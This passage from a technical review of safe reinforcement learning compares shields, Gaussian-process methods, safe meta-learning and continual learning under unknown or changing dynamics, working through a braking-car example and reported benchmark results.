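| Human work | Writing the model and proving it safe | Finding a large enough invariant set |

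The proofs take some skill. The case studies needed 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

In principle, the second system requires less knowledge of the equations, but in the experiments Goodall calculated the backup controllers from the simulators' equations. A designer who does not know a physical system's equations would have to find a backup controller another way, and it would have to work for every plausible value of the hidden parameters. Goodall leaves computing the backup controller during operation to future work.

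Feng and colleagues criticize Gaussian-process methods for safety assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". Someone still has to establish that their own assumptions are true, but these are easier to interpret, since an engineer can argue about the steepest slope on a railway more readily than about the right kernel.

### If friction changes after the bounds have narrowed

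In the train example, $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are constant, and the system replaces a bound only with a tighter one. Suppose it has narrowed $\theta$ to between 0.85 and 0.95, and then wet leaves reduce the true value to 0.6. The shield still lets the train delay braking until 247 m before the stopping point, and the train passes that point at 10.2 m/s. The initial bounds allowed for $\theta = 0.6$, so a shield that still used them would have stopped the train in time.

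Feng and colleagues reset the bounds at the start of each episode, which handles changes between episodes. For changes within an episode, their language allows unknown functions of time. The aircraft study uses one for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which can change by at most 3 m/s each second. A designer could treat $\theta$ the same way. If it can change by at most 0.001 per second, a bound has to be 0.06 wider after one minute. This works for brakes that slowly heat up, but a patch of leaves changes $\theta$ almost instantly. A rate limit high enough for that would make old measurements nearly useless.

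A Gaussian process has a similar problem, because it treats all its data as coming from the same dynamics. Suppose the data contain 100 steps of full braking on a road with $\mu = 0.8$, where the car slows at 7.85 m/s². The friction then halves, and 10 new steps at 3.92 m/s² are added. If all 110 steps have similar inputs, the prediction is close to their average, 7.49 m/s², with a small standard deviation. The ellipsoids are then narrow and in the wrong place. The invariant set may also be wrong, because the backup controller can no longer perform as the designer calculated. A designer could treat the change in friction as a disturbance from the start, but this would make the invariant set smaller. Goodall doesn't discuss changes in the dynamics.

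### If the equations omit an effect

The train model has no tyre limit like the braking car's. If the designer used the train model for that car, gentle braking would push the estimates toward $\theta = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, and further gentle braking would only tighten the wrong bounds. With $B = 8$ m/s², the shield would rely on a stopping distance of 25 m at 20 m/s. At $\mu = 0.3$, a car that started braking 25 m from the obstacle would hit it at 15.9 m/s.

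The designer can avoid this by modelling the deceleration as the smaller of the requested deceleration and $\mu g$. Gentle braking then can't raise the lower bound on $\mu$ above the friction the tyres have actually delivered. Feng and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only if the equations describe the real system correctly, but their algorithm doesn't compare predictions with measurements to detect a wrong model.

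A Gaussian process can learn effects that are missing from the designer's equations, if they appear in its data. If the data covered only gentle braking, its predictions for hard braking would be very uncertain. The shield couldn't confirm that full braking would stop the car, so it would hand control to the backup controller, which would brake and produce the missing data. This is safer than extrapolating a straight line, but only if the backup controller works. The theorem assumes that the backup controller's invariant set is correct, but a designer who left the tyre limit out of that controller's equations would get a set that is too large.

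## Learning again after the dynamics have changed

A shield with an outdated model keeps making the same mistake until its model is updated. The policy can also keep learning from data collected under the new dynamics. This corrects errors that a fixed policy would repeat, but the system has to collect the data while its policy is still wrong.

When a car has to relearn where to brake, the braking point it starts from matters as much as how fast it learns. Suppose the car that brakes 37.8 m from the obstacle meets a road with $\mu = 0.3$ and moves its braking point back by 5 m after each collision. It crashes seven times, first at 13.3 m/s and last at about 1 m/s, before it stops in time. If it had started by braking at 75 m, it would have stopped with 7 m to spare, and it could then have moved its braking point closer to the obstacle without crashing.

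### A starting policy for every task

Meta-reinforcement learning trains on many environments, called tasks, to find a starting policy that needs only a few updates in a new one. The safe version also puts a limit on cost. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train this starting policy, the meta-policy $\pi_\phi$, by solving

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_\tau(\pi_\phi \text{ after one update on } \tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C,\tau}(\pi_\phi) \le d + \delta_C \;\text{ for every task } \tau.$$

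The objective counts reward after the update, but the constraint applies to the policy before the update. If the allowance $\delta_C$ is zero, the meta-policy must be safe in every task before it is updated. For a car that may meet friction as low as 0.3, this means the meta-policy has to brake at 68.0 m.

In the new task, each update changes the policy to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

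The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more future reward an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The weight $u$ on cost has the same role as the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, but the algorithm solves for $u$ again at each update, so it doesn't lag behind the violation. A larger $\eta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and $\eta$ grows with $u$.

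In an invented example, a policy coasts or brakes with equal probability. Coasting has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.2, and braking has −0.5 and −0.2. With $u = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the update raises the probability of coasting from 50% to 73%. If meeting the cost limit requires $u = 5$, and this raises $\eta$ to 2, the update instead lowers the probability from 50% to 38%.

The advantages are those of the old policy, so they predict the new policy's cost less well the further it is from the old one. The method therefore allows for that distance in the constraint, similar to the error term in CPO's bound. If the old policy meets the limit, the new one does too, so the next update can start from it. Xu and Zhu use the term "anytime safety" to mean that every intermediate policy meets the limit, as well as the final one.

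The guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of collision per drive, and the car makes 20 drives with each of 15 successive policies. It could average 30 collisions over those 300 drives without violating the guarantee.

Xu and Zhu's guarantee also depends on knowing the advantages in the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that it assumes a known test task. When a parameter is hidden, the system has to estimate the advantages from its own recent data. An estimate that understates cost can make the next policy unsafe.

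The theorem also involves a tradeoff between reward and safety. With $\delta_C = 0$, the cost limit $d$ holds strictly, but the reward guarantee is relative to the best policy under a tighter limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is tightened by 39,600 times a product of constants, one of which reflects how much the tasks differ. If $d$ is 25, the tighter limit becomes negative once that product exceeds about 0.0006, and the guarantee is then empty because no policy has a negative cost. With the full allowance for $\delta_C$, the guarantee is relative to the true optimum, but the cost may exceed $d by as much as the limit was tightened in the first case.

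The experiments used six simulated tasks, three in locomotion and three in collision avoidance. Xu and Zhu tracked the highest cost on any test task for up to 15 updates. This is a good measure because it includes the intermediate policies and doesn't average a high cost in one environment with lower costs in others. The abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the constraint, up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing than earlier methods.

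### Learning which task it is

Ni and Kamgarpour do not assume that the task is known. In simulation, they sample tasks until they have a finite set that covers nearly all of the distribution, and learn a near-optimal policy for each task in the set. They also learn one safe policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin in every task.

In the real environment, the algorithm picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise. The probability $\alpha$ starts at zero. The algorithm compares the measured reward and cost with the predictions, drops the candidate if they differ by more than chance would explain, and raises $\alpha$ if they keep agreeing.

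The car's safe policy brakes at 68.0 m, and a candidate policy might brake at 37.8 m. With a 10% limit on collisions, the car could use the candidate on one drive in ten even at $\mu = 0.3$, where that policy always crashes. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every mixture meets the constraint with high probability, but the constraint applies to the average over the random choice of policy.

This caution also slows learning. Suppose the safe policy's margin is 10% of the largest possible value, and the designer plans a million episodes and accepts a 1% probability of failure. The published rule requires about 63,000 episodes with the safe policy before the candidate runs, and the wait starts again for each new candidate. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that matches their algorithm's data requirement up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm could make the requirement grow much more slowly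 in the hardest cases.

The requirement also grows with the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. If each of five parameters needs ten values, the collection has 100,000 tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when many parameters vary uniformly. They also measure the distance between tasks by total variation. In a noise-free simulator, any change in the dynamics makes this distance 1, so a finite collection can cover a continuous range of friction only if the model includes noise.

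In a 7 × 7 gridworld with unknown test tasks, the algorithm learned more efficiently than Xu and Zhu's method and two algorithms without a training phase, and it stayed safe while exploring.

Another approach includes the learner's uncertainty in the safety calculation. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) learns the probability of avoiding unsafe regions indefinitely, starting from each combination of physical state and belief about the task. If the braking car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and its controller considers $\mu = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.3$ equally likely, its probability of staying safe is at most 50%, because it can stop in time only if $\mu = 0.5$. Such a calculation can also include the benefit of an early test brake, which changes the belief while the car still has room to act on it.

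### Violations counted during learning

Most of the results so far describe finished policies. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead added up the cost during training as the environment changed. In two of their benchmarks, a simulated HalfCheetah or four-legged Ant loses or regains legs every million steps, while the speed limit stays the same. In the third, a robot arm has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug.

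Continual learning adds the problem of forgetting. A car that adapts to winter roads should still know how to drive in summer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old skills by adding a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly weight $\theta_i$ affected the choice of actions in an earlier task. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table gives the total cost per visit to a task, with the arm's success rate in brackets. CPPO-PID is the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues.

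| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 (89%) |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 (88%) |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 (85%) |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 (12%) |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 801 | 18,057 (1%) |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 (14%) |

Using EWC to retain old tasks did not by itself make the robots safe, since PPO with EWC had about the same cost as plain PPO. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both damaged robots. On HalfCheetah, the difference between its cost and CPO's was small compared with the variation between runs, but on the Ant its cost was 61% below that of the next best method. On the arm, the methods with the lowest costs mostly failed the task.

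These totals include the cost incurred while first learning each task, so they don't isolate the effect of a change. The cost curves are more direct evidence. Coursey and colleagues found that violations rose for all methods at the start of a new task, even though the constraint hadn't changed. CPO's cost spiked when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC avoided the spike, but its success rate shows that it rarely pushed the button. The arm's goal changed along with the physics, so only the damaged robots test a change in physics alone.

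The damaged robots are also a lenient test, because a robot that runs badly is usually too slow to break a speed limit, whereas a car that brakes badly can still be unsafe. The algorithms were also given the task boundaries, but a real controller would first have to detect the change. A million steps would take about 14 hours of driving at the 20 steps per second of SafeDPA's small car, compared with 17 minutes for that car's fine-tuning.

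To reduce violations, Coursey and colleagues tried a second variant of EWC that gave less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour, so that later training could overwrite them. This failed, with a total cost on HalfCheetah of 6,294, close to that of ordinary EWC. Reducing the protection made these weights easier to change but did not train the policy to replace unsafe actions with safe ones.

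### When the parameter keeps moving

After a single change, a learner can eventually catch up. Under steady drift it may never do so. Suppose the friction available to a car falls by 0.01 per drive as its tyres wear, and after each drive the controller corrects a fraction $k$ of the error in its estimate. The error settles where each correction only cancels the latest drift:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\text{drift per drive}}{k}.$$

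With $k = 0.1$, the friction estimate lags the true value by 0.1. When the true friction reaches 0.4, the controller still uses 0.5, so it starts braking 40.8 m from the obstacle and hits it at 8.9 m/s. More drives don't help, because the friction keeps falling during them.

A larger $k$ reduces the lag but makes the estimate noisier. If each measurement of friction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the estimate is 0.023 for $k = 0.1$ and 0.058 for $k = 0.5$. The lag with $k = 0.5$ is 0.02, but that still makes the car brake more than 2 m too late. Subtracting the lag from the estimate would remove this error if the designer knows how fast the friction drifts.

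Theoretical guarantees for learning under drift require similar knowledge. Ding and Lavaei's *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* lets rewards, constraints and dynamics vary arbitrarily over time, as long as the total variation stays within known budgets. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) instead looks for a pattern in the changes by treating the sequence of tasks as a decision problem, in which the current task is the state and the action is the starting point for learning the next one.

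### Tightening the limits before a change

If changes follow a pattern, a controller can also become more cautious before they happen. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for a simulated car merging onto a highway. Its system, LILAC+, describes current conditions by a context of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the level of sensor noise. These affect how traffic responds to the car and what its sensors detect, but the car's own physics don't change.

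LILAC+ counts how often each pair of contexts has occurred in succession and uses the counts to forecast the most likely sequence of contexts, giving extra weight to staying in the same one. It then uses the forecast to adjust the safety layer in three ways.

- It changes the required gaps, the time to collision and the closing speed to suit the expected traffic.
- It compares the speed of the forecast change with the speed at which the system can adapt. If their ratio $\rho$ is above 1, the requirements become stricter.
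- It converts the remaining safety budget into a limit on the cost of the next action.

The required speed is a change in context per step, but the paper estimates the system's capacity from the size of the largest recent change the system recovered from without a fallback action. To compare the two, a designer would have to divide that size by the time the recovery took.

The limit on the next action is

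$$\text{limit}_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + pR_t + q\max(0,\rho_t - 1)},$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $N_t$ the number of steps left, $R_t$ the predicted risk, and $p$ and $q$ are weights. With a budget of 5 and 100 steps left, the first factor spreads the budget evenly, at 0.05 per step. If $R = 1$, $\rho = 1.5$, $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the second factor is one third and the limit falls to about 0.017. As long as every action costs no more than its limit, the total can't exceed the budget.

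This works best for graded costs, such as a penalty that grows as the gap to the next car shrinks. If a violation costs 1 and anything else costs 0, limits of 0.05 and 0.017 both forbid every action expected to cause a violation, so the budget of five violations becomes a ban. The ban holds only if the estimated context is right, because the calculation uses the predicted cost of an action. If no action meets all the requirements, a fallback that is assumed to be safe takes over.

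Tomashevskiy measured violations while the context was changing, over 30 runs from 10 random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints account for 98% of the reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by a further 8%. It also kept slightly less clearance than the fixed constraints, which suggests that it timed its caution better. Its violation count averages 1.55 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which would be impossible if each run contributed a single whole-number count. Each run's figure must therefore be an average over several episodes, so the small spread is a poor guide to how much one drive can differ from another.

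These figures come from the test with the strongest changes. The paper also reports fewer violations than both baselines when the context is constant, when it changes in ways seen in training, and when it changes in unseen ways, but only as trends in charts, without a separate violation count for each condition. The safety generalization gap is therefore unknown.

LILAC+ also had much less to infer than a controller facing a hidden parameter, because its detector reads the context directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that a wrong context, or a change not covered by the predictor's past data, can produce the wrong constraints. A model that counts past transitions has no data on a change that has never happened, so it would not predict the first patch of ice. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a stage that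 discovers hidden contexts before forecasting them.
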